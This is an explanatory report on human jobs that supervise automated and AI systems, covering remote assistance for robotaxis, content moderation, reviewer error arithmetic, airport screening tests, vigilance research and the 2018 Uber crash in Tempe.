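# Jobs Created to Supervise Automated and AI Decisions: What the Evidence Shows

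## What these jobs are and why they exist

Automated systems drive taxis, rank job applicants, read medical scans and delete social media posts. The companies, hospitals and public agencies that run these systems also employ people to supervise them. Some sit in test cars and watch the road, some wait in operations centres for requests from driverless vehicles, and others sign reports that software has drafted. Researchers have studied similar work in aviation, nuclear power and factory control for decades, but AI has brought it to professions that previously had no automated systems to supervise.

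A supervisor is a person whose assigned duty is to watch, assist, check or approve the output of an automated system while it is in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Their definition requires both monitoring and intervening, so a person who can see a fault but has no means of acting on it meets only part of it.

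### What supervision is not

Supervising an AI system is different from using it as a decision aid, though people often confuse the two. A doctor who consults an AI tool while making a diagnosis is still doing the doctor's own work. Gaube and colleagues stress that the distinction is between roles, so one person can hold both. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is a user, but becomes an overseer when reversing or changing a faulty output and reporting the pattern to the people who maintain the system. Doubtful cases again depend on whether someone has been assigned to supervise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that chatbot companies tell their customers to check important answers. Such a warning may be sensible, but it does not create a supervisory job.

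Labelling data is a different job from supervising decisions. An annotator marks up examples from which a system learns and has no say over what the finished system decides about a particular person. The two jobs are confused because of the phrase "human in the loop", which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find applied both to annotators and to managers who can overrule a hiring recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the confusion to the phrase's separate histories in three fields. In aviation the human in the loop prevented harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorised an action, and in machine learning the human supplied training data.

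Auditors, finally, examine a system's record rather than its live output. A developer who looks for declining accuracy over several months, or a compliance officer who reads a quarter's complaints, may change how the system behaves later, but it is too late to change the decisions already in the file. Elapsed time is a poor way to tell auditing from supervision. If an agency holds a week's decisions until someone has reviewed them, that person is supervising, because each decision can still change. A moderator who restores a post that software deleted yesterday is a borderline case, but this is also supervision, because the moderator is handling a single case and can still change its outcome.

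### Five forms of the work

Supervising jobs differ in what the person does and at what moment.

The most familiar form is continuous watching. A safety driver sits inside a vehicle under test and must take over when the automation errs. The driver decides when to step in, often without an alarm or request. Road conditions determine how much time the driver has, and once in control, the driver makes the final decision. Some events are too fast even for an attentive person. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, where a human can adjust the settings beforehand but cannot correct the braking as it happens.

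In some of these jobs, a person answers requests from the machine. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, employs agents for remote assistance, which means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice from a distance while the vehicle keeps control of the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not watch any vehicle continuously. The vehicle's software sends a question, an agent replies, and the software can use the reply or reject it. The company puts the median one-way network delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, but these figures do not show how long an agent has to think. It is less clear how much protection the software's control gives, since it can reject bad advice only if it can recognise it as bad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on a US Senate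 inquiry into seven companies, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo vehicle relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

A case reviewer checks single automated decisions, before or after they take effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists reviewed exam marks. An AI system had graded 82 student answers, and each participant had 20 minutes to find its mistakes, a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. In this kind of job, the work begins after the system has produced its output, and the number of decisions determines how fast the reviewer must go. The reviewer has the final say on each mark, at least formally.

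Escalation means passing a flagged case to a person or team with more time, knowledge or power to act. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care warning system that monitors patients and raises alerts. The clinician on the ward can change the system's priorities or refer a case to senior staff when the software has missed something. The ward clinician starts the referral, the patient's condition limits how long the senior doctor can take, and the senior doctor decides. Waymo has made a similar function a separate job. Its Event Response Team, based only in the United States, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

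Sign-off is formal approval by which a qualified person takes responsibility for a machine's output. For example, a radiologist corrects and signs an AI-drafted report on a patient's scan. The work starts when the draft enters the queue, and the time available depends on how urgent the scan is and how long the queue is. The radiologist makes the final decision, because the hospital does not release the report without a signature.

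Baum and Laux distinguish between signing off on a decision and watching over it. They call a person a "gate" if the process cannot continue without their approval, and a "switch" if they can step in but the process continues when they do nothing. They illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At its fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Although these levels are adjacent, inaction has the opposite effect, so a supervisor whose distraction causes a delay at level five would let a mistake through at level six.

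Their definition of an overseer is stricter than the one given above. They reserve the title for people with the preparation and real capacity to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk, which excludes someone who clicks "approve" on everything. That is a fair standard for judging whether oversight works, but it is too narrow for describing employment, because the person who clicks "approve" all day still holds the job and may still take the blame.

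### Why organisations create them

The plainest reason these jobs exist is that automated systems can't handle everything on their own. According to Markey's office, remote assistance exists because a vehicle sometimes meets a situation in which it cannot proceed or is uncertain how to. Other problems are harder to see. Gaube and colleagues list models that lose accuracy as conditions change, breakdowns in unfamiliar circumstances, deliberate attacks, and outputs that are technically sound but discriminatory. A stalled car is easy to notice, but someone has to check a ranking of job applicants to find out whether it is unfair.

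The law is another reason these jobs exist. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the EU's data protection law restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux observe that an organisation could meet the wording of the data protection rule by adding a person who approves everything, whereas the AI Act requires that the person actually be able to oversee the system. An employer concerned mainly with compliance may therefore create quite different jobs depending on which rule it is trying to meet.

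Liability is a less comfortable reason for these jobs. When a supervisor's name is on a decision, patients, customers and courts know whom to hold to account, and Faas and colleagues count accountability among the ethical grounds for oversight. However, Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed arrangements make people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of human control.

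Organisations also want the public to trust them. Waymo presents its account of remote assistance as part of an effort to earn that trust through transparency. But all seven companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their staff step in remotely, so the public does not know how much the cars depend on remote staff.

### Dedicated posts and added duties

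The jobs of safety driver and remote assistant exist because of automation. Many other supervisors already had a profession, and their employer added supervision to their duties. Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company, have the same job title as before, though part of their work has changed. They analyse the job advertisement, assess the candidates that an algorithm recommends, and search for others by hand. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that they keep final responsibility for who gets contacted.

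Each arrangement has a weakness. A dedicated supervisor may know how the system behaves better than the subject it deals with. An experienced professional knows the subject but, as Faas and colleagues note, moves from exercising judgement to monitoring a machine's output, which can be monotonous, stressful and remote from the skills that drew the person to the work. Baum and Laux add that a professional who helps to produce a decision is poorly placed to check it, because the two roles conflict. They suggest a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation. This can help, but when Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

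There is no reliable count, national or global, of how many people do this work. One reason is that some people do it as an added duty within an existing job. A radiologist who signs AI-drafted reports, for example, appears in employment statistics as a radiologist. Dedicated posts are hard to count because of how jobs are categorized. The United States still uses a classification from 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules its replacement for use from 2028.

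The available figures each cover only some of these jobs. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The number employed is higher, because filling 70 seats around the clock takes nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, before any allowance for holidays or sickness.

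Content moderation employs more people, but the only long series of figures shows a decline. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the European Union in the first half of 2024. Social Media Today gives 3,738 for the first half of 2026, a fall of about 41%, although the company had added 64 since the previous half-year. Over the same six months TikTok removed around 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them by automated means without human review. Moderators also handle posts that users report, so not all of them supervise a machine all day. The figures also come from TikTok itself, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found problems of consistency and completeness in the EU disclosures of all eight large platforms they examined. Their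 main tests did not cover staff numbers, however, and a fall this large is hard to attribute to sloppy reporting.

Job advertisements suggest demand for newer kinds of supervisor. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) predicts roles such as "Agentic System Monitor" and "AI Incident Manager", and cites about 1,500 US openings for an "AI Reviewer" on the job site Indeed. Employers may never fill some of these openings, and the title could easily cover data labelling. A World Economic Forum report (2026) counts 1.3 million new AI roles, but its examples are engineers and data annotators, so the figure does not show demand for supervisors. The evidence supports neither a general boom nor a general decline in supervising jobs.

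### Automation bias

The value of any of these jobs depends on the supervisor forming a judgement independently of the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A supervisor who checks properly and then agrees with the machine is not showing this bias. The bias becomes a problem when the machine is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an incorrect answer from an AI system, because the suggestion drew some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

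People can also be biased against the machine. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. A distrustful supervisor can do harm by reversing correct decisions. Even careful supervisors can be biased towards the machine. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that they have adopted its criteria for when a patient is in danger. The clinician may check every alert carefully, and even overrule some, but still miss the same problems the system misses. This is a conceptual argument, and Baum and Laux have not measured the effect, but it implies that diligence alone does not make a check independent.

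The kind of output also affects how hard it is to review. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), drawing on policing, contrasts a tool that produces a score with a general-purpose system that writes an analysis. An officer can check whether a score fits what else is known about the case. A fluent written assessment replaces the officer's own reasoning, and to find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, which uses up the time the system was supposed to save. The argument is a little too strong, since a reviewer can check names, dates and quotations against the file quite quickly. It holds best for omissions, because nothing on the page shows the reviewer that a fact is missing.

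## What counts as failure and how it is measured

An approval looks the same in the record whether the supervisor checked the machine's output carefully or never opened the file. Counting approvals and overrides is therefore a poor way to judge the work. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, treats oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues ask whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By either standard, a supervisor who rarely steps in may be doing a better job than one who often does.

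### The kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is a miss, in which the machine is wrong and the supervisor lets its output stand. In a wrongful reversal, the machine is right and the supervisor overrides it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out uncertain signals from noise, to the search for faulty outputs. The theory separates a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from their readiness to raise an alarm. A supervisor who becomes more suspicious will miss fewer errors but reverse more correct decisions, without getting any better at telling them apart.

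A correct objection that comes too late also amounts to a miss if the process does not wait for approval. A simple tally of right and wrong answers would still count it as a success.

Supervisors can also cause errors that the machine would not have made alone, as when a remote assistant's wrong information led a Waymo vehicle to pass a stopped school bus. In document review, a reviewer may rightly override a wrong figure but replace it with another wrong figure, so the override does not correct the error.

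Approving without looking is harder to detect, because the result is usually fine. If a machine is right 95% of the time, so is a person who approves everything it produces. When the machine errs, the approval looks like an honest mistake. To tell the two apart, an employer needs other evidence, such as how long the reviewer had the case open. Even that is weak, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

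### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 500 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each check the full set.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected (of 500) | 200 | 350 |
| Correct decisions wrongly reversed (of 9,500) | 190 | 40 |
| Total overrides | 390 (3.9%) | 390 (3.9%) |
| Errors remaining | 490 | 190 |

Reviewer A leaves 300 of the original errors in place and adds 190 new ones, for a net reduction of ten errors. Reviewer B achieves a net reduction of 310. A manager who saw only the override rate would think they were equally good. A third reviewer could have the same 3.9% rate by making 390 overrides, all of them wrong, which would raise the number of errors to 890.

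The condition for review to help follows from the same arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Before review, the error rate is *e*. After review, it is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*, which is the errors left in place plus the new ones. The second figure is smaller than the first when

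*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

Review helps only if the error rate times the share of errors caught exceeds the rate of correct decisions times the share wrongly reversed. For Reviewer A, the two products are 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so the review barely helps. For Reviewer B, they are 0.035 and 0.004. Because every override here either corrects an error or reverses a correct decision, more than half of the overrides must be corrections for review to help. The share is 51% for Reviewer A and 90% for Reviewer B.

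This condition becomes harder to meet as the machine improves. Suppose only 100 of the system's 10,000 decisions are now wrong, and both reviewers catch errors and wrongly reverse correct decisions at the same rates as before. Reviewer A now corrects 40 errors and wrongly reverses 198 correct decisions, leaving 258 errors where the machine alone would have made 100. Reviewer B still helps, leaving about 72. This calculation is probably too favorable to the reviewers, because it assumes that people find the same share of errors when errors become rare. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, cites a series of experiments in which people were less likely to detect rare targets.

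The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not. At an airport, a needless bag search takes a few minutes, while a missed bomb could kill everyone on board. If one miss does as much harm as 1,000 needless searches, a screener can search up to 1,000 harmless bags for every threat found before the harm outweighs the benefit. Anyone who applies the formula to a real job first has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and also has to include the cost of the reviewer's time.

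### Finding out which decisions were right

An override log shows the total number of overrides but not how many corrected an error. Counting those requires an independent way of knowing the right answers, and each available method has its own bias.

The most direct way to measure missed errors is to have a second person review a sample of decisions. The sample has to include approvals, because that is where the misses are, and it has to be large, because misses are rare. Reviewer A approved 9,610 decisions, of which 300 were wrong, and Reviewer B approved the same number, of which 150 were wrong. A random sample of 200 approvals from each would contain about six errors for A and three for B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 approvals each, the figures would be about 62 and 31, which is convincing but takes ten times the work. The second reviewer may also repeat the first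 one's mistakes, especially if they can see the earlier answer or learned the job from the same software. Errors that both people miss are not counted, so supervision looks better than it is.

Measuring failure by appeals takes less work, because the people affected do the checking. However, people who were wrongly approved have no reason to appeal, so reversals mainly reveal wrongful refusals, and a reviewer could reduce them by approving everybody. A low reversal rate may also mean that few people know how to appeal.

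Incident reports have a similar problem, since they cover only errors that someone noticed and reported. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate without a count of the cases handled. Ten incidents would be alarming in 1,000 cases but might be a good record in a million. A company that encourages staff to report problems will also appear to get worse.

A natural experiment uses a change that the researchers did not arrange, as when a software glitch gave child-welfare staff wrong risk scores. The supervisors are doing their ordinary work and do not know that anyone will study it, so the conditions are much less artificial than in a test. The weakness is that other things may change at the same time. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) gives an example from aviation. The United States introduced universal passenger and baggage screening in January 1973,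 and hijackings of its airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Rahmanan notes that screening alone cannot account for the drop. Still, the comparison reflects attacks that people did not attempt because they expected to be caught, which a detection test leaves out.

### Planted errors at the X-ray machine

In the remaining methods, the tester creates cases whose answers are already known. Airports do this with fake images and with real objects. Not all baggage screeners supervise automation in the strict sense. Some officers in the United States do, because they resolve alarms raised by explosives detection machines. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners judged the images unaided. The measurement problems are much the same for both groups.

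The fake-image method is known as threat image projection. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife at a random position in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without the fake; otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. The system records each fake as a hit or a miss. Airports use the scores to monitor staff, EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. The fakes also make threats appear more often, which should help screeners stay alert.

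Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events, from 728 screeners over four years. They first examined how many fake images a screener must see before the score reflects skill more than chance. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the earlier periods, about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough first indication. A reliability of at least 0.8 is usually recommended when a score has consequences for an individual, and this took 214 images on average over a half-year. By the last half-year it took 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. Scores had risen over time and bunched near the top, so they no longer separated people well. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned to recognise the images.

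The researchers then compared the scores on fake images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had about 1.5 times the odds of detecting a real item. This is good evidence that the fakes measure something relevant. However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. An airport can therefore use fake images to compare screeners, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

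One possible reason for the gap is that some fake threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from a large European airport to 83 professional screeners, who saw each image either with or without its threat. In about one image in six, the threat lined up unnaturally with the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without such images, the miss rate at that airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This effect is small, so unless the airports differ a great deal, most of the gap between fake and real items must have another cause, and the way testers hide real objects is a likely one.

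A more serious limitation is that this kind of system recorded hits and misses on bags with a fake threat, but not how often screeners raised an alarm over a harmless bag. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score, even though the queue would grow and colleagues would have to search every bag by hand. The data therefore give *c* in the break-even condition, but not *r*. Buser and colleagues point out that a different version of the technology, which shows complete prepared images of bags, can also include bags without a threat and so measure false alarms.

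Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. It is more reasonable to conclude that the bag is unsafe, because the screener saw something suspicious that the software did not put there. Researchers have used the same method by planting errors in draft patient messages, and any employer who adopts it needs to make sure that staff do not learn to look only for planted errors and miss real ones.

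### What covert tests found in the United States

Covert tests avoid the artificial look of projected images and cover the whole checkpoint, including hand searches. The best-known results were leaked. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens air passengers, in 67 of 70 attempts.

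Chance does not explain this result, since even allowing for the small sample, the underlying failure rate for tests of this kind would be between about 88% and 98%. It is less clear who or what failed. John Roth, then Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, described that year's tests to Congress without giving the classified results. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, said that the tests covered the whole checkpoint and that the failures came from technology and procedures as well as human error. The 96% is therefore not a miss rate for screeners, because an officer may have had nothing to notice if the scanner gave no alarm. Roth also said that the auditors had no special knowledge or training and tested eight airports, whereas ABC had described "Red Teams" at dozens of airports.

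Screeners at the European airport found 79% of items, and the contrast with the American figure shows how much covert test results depend on the test's design. The European figure covers only items in baggage that went through the X-ray machine, and the airport ran the tests itself. The odds of detection in the airport's hardest group of tests were about one-eighth of the odds in the easiest group. Without knowing how hard the American tests were, nobody can use the two figures to compare the workforces.

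In the next American round of tests, in 2017, the failure rate was around 80%, according to an ABC source cited by International Airport Review. The report was classified, so the public again cannot check whether the testers used comparable items and methods, and the drop from 96% may not mean that screening improved.

TSA also runs its own covert tests, and these are biased in the opposite direction. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, reported that TSA had hired a contractor to repeat local tests at 40 airports. Officers did worse on the contractor's tests, which suggested that the local results had overstated their performance. Some airports had struggled to find testers whom the officers would not recognise.

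The problem persisted after TSA set up a headquarters team to check the local results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared detection rates across about 15,600 tests, using scenarios that both headquarters and local staff had run. At passenger checkpoints, headquarters testers recorded lower detection rates than local testers in all three half-year periods, and the gap was larger than TSA's rules allowed. For checked baggage, the difference was within the limit. GAO's staff also watched some tests and found likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer said colleagues often recognised the bag because the testers used the same one every time. TSA had been reporting the local figures to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

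Another TSA office used stricter methods. It chose airports at random, told the local security director only just before a test began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly. These precautions cost money and limit the number of tests, so an organisation must choose between many doubtful results and a few good ones.

Even a good test is of little use if nobody acts on the results. By September 2018, that office had submitted nine security weaknesses to TSA's process for fixing them, and TSA had formally resolved none of them through it. In the most recent round, the department restricted the key finding of a November 2025 Inspector General's report to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Neither that article nor GAO's public report gives a failure rate.

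### Missing denominators

The test results are secret, so TSA defends its record by citing what its officers find. Rahmanan reports that when Newsweek asked about its effectiveness, the agency pointed to the thousands of prohibited items found each year, including a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. These are real successes, but the count leaves out the items that got through. If officers found 5,000 items, that could be 95% of about 5,260 or 5% of 100,000.

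Measuring how well officers detect prohibited items requires knowing how many items were present, and in ordinary work nobody knows that. TSA does know how many passengers it screens, but that number only gives the share of passengers found with an item, which depends on how many people carry one as well as on how good the officers are. Planted errors and covert tests are valuable because the tester sets the number of errors or items to be found.

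Even then, the data can be incomplete. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports sent no fake-image results to TSA's national database in the 2013 financial year. Software problems on some new X-ray machines had forced staff to switch the fake images off, and some older machines could not upload results automatically. By 2014 all the largest airports were reporting, but many small ones were not. TSA used the database to decide which images were too easy or too hard, so it set the difficulty of the test mostly from results at large airports. The follow-up entry to GAO (2016) now lists the recommendation to collect complete data as implemented.

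Outsiders have even less information about most newer supervising jobs. Driverless-car companies, for example, refuse to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so nobody else can work out whether a mistake like the one with the school bus happens once in a thousand interventions or once in a million.

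## Safety drivers and the limits of continuous attention

A safety driver has to notice a mistake that the car rarely makes, work out what is going wrong, and steer or brake within a few seconds. Until then the car may drive well for hours, and the safety driver should keep watching without intervening. An ordinary driver who looks away soon drifts out of the lane, but a safety driver can usually look away without consequence because the car keeps driving.

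### What the clock experiments found

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected less the longer they watched, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. He then built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. This decline in detecting rare events as time spent watching grows is called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed.

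Vigilance declines quickly. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of monotonous work. Many jobs could tolerate a loss of that size, but a safety driver may meet only one serious hazard in months of work and has to catch it.

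Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched one of Mackworth's clocks and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Those who worked without interruption missed more double steps and reacted more slowly to the lights as the session went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline, so a poor attitude to work is unlikely to explain it.

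### Why rare targets are easier to miss

In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun tested how the frequency of targets affects people's ability to detect them. Every two seconds they showed people a row of six disks and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows containing a target ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people became less willing to report one, so they found a smaller share of the targets but also raised fewer false alarms.

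One explanation is that people learn how often to expect a target. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports the idea that observers at first overestimate how common targets are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Reporting fewer is reasonable if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but dangerous in a test car, where a false alarm means a needless tap on the brake and a miss can kill someone.

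Each improvement in a driverless car's software makes failures rarer and therefore harder for the safety driver to catch. Laboratory studies may understate this problem, because the classic results that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from experiments with about 30 targets an hour, far more than the number of emergencies on a normal test drive. But a safety driver has much more at stake than a volunteer looking at disks, so the laboratory percentages do not apply on the road.

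### Failing to see or failing to look

Researchers still disagree about whether people lose some ability to recognise a target or just become more reluctant to report one. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of ability in the great majority of them.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss is an artefact. In many modern experiments, people raise almost no false alarms. If they then become more cautious, their detections fall but their false alarms hardly can, so the standard calculation wrongly shows a loss of ability. To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures and mixed in tempting wrong answers, such as creatures without four legs. Comparing only the targets and the tempting wrong answers, they found that people grew more cautious over time but could still tell the two apart as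 well as before. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, accept the narrower point that commonly used tasks produce too few false alarms to separate the two explanations reliably.

People may also stop watching for part of the time because they look away or think about something else. When researchers reanalysed a large set of vigilance data with a method that allows for such lapses, they no longer found a loss of ability and found lapses instead. This matters to employers because feedback may help someone who has become too cautious, but someone looking at a phone needs to look up.

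Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* contrasts overload theory, in which watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover, with motivational theories and underload theory, in which the work is too dull to hold attention. Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with overload theory, because taking the call restored performance even though it was not a rest. Underload theory does not easily explain why See and colleagues found that in some tasks people lost more ability when the images came faster, since a faster task ought to be less dull. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain everything, and in September 2026 Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still treated the cause as unsettled in *Advances in vigilance research*.

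An employer who blames lapses in attention on underload has reason to give the watcher more to do, while one who blames overload has reason to give them less. Uber gave its safety drivers more to do, but its aim was to put more cars on the road.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, its cameras and records of the safety driver's phone use. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

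| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
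| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software had the pedestrian in view for more than five seconds but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

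Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver a chance to act. If full automated braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not use it to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

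This left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency. NTSB investigators found that the street lighting was good enough and nothing blocked the view. They estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react.

The safety driver told investigators that she had been dealing with the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

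The NTSB attributed the driver's inattention to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. This fits someone who had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. It does not look like the vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured, because the NTSB found no sign of fatigue, and the long glance on the earlier lap came more than 20 minutes before the crash, so her attention did not simply fade as the trip went on. Nobody can say when the habit began, because investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked at any video of her before the crash.

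### What Uber had removed

When this safety driver began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The company told investigators that the tablet had made note-taking simpler and that the change let it run more cars.

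The NTSB accepted that the note-taking had become simpler, but pointed out that the remaining person now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road. The change also removed someone who might have seen the hazard or objected to the phone. An extra task may relieve a safety driver's boredom, but it is unsafe if it takes their eyes off the road.

Uber could also have discovered the problem through the camera that faced the safety driver in each car, but managers checked the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 people who had broken the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing, it is impossible to tell how common phone use was. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had a clean record and had received a performance award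 for the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its staff and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

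### Test drivers in 2025 and 2026

Safety drivers still work in the industry. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, based on US workplace safety data that TechCrunch obtained. Sudden braking and swerving caused whiplash and sprains. One driver took 175 days off work after a Waymo vehicle braked hard for children in its path. In another case, the steering wheel spun, caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

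Uber had required its safety drivers to hold their hands just above the wheel. That position lets drivers take over faster in an emergency, but it keeps their hands close to a wheel that can move without warning.

According to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, injuries rose as Waymo and Zoox drove more test miles, so the job may not have become more dangerous. Responsibility for the injuries is also divided. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that 11 of the injuries in 2025 were at Transdev, a contractor that employs testers for Waymo. A contractor can change testers' shifts and training but presumably can't change the cars' braking software.

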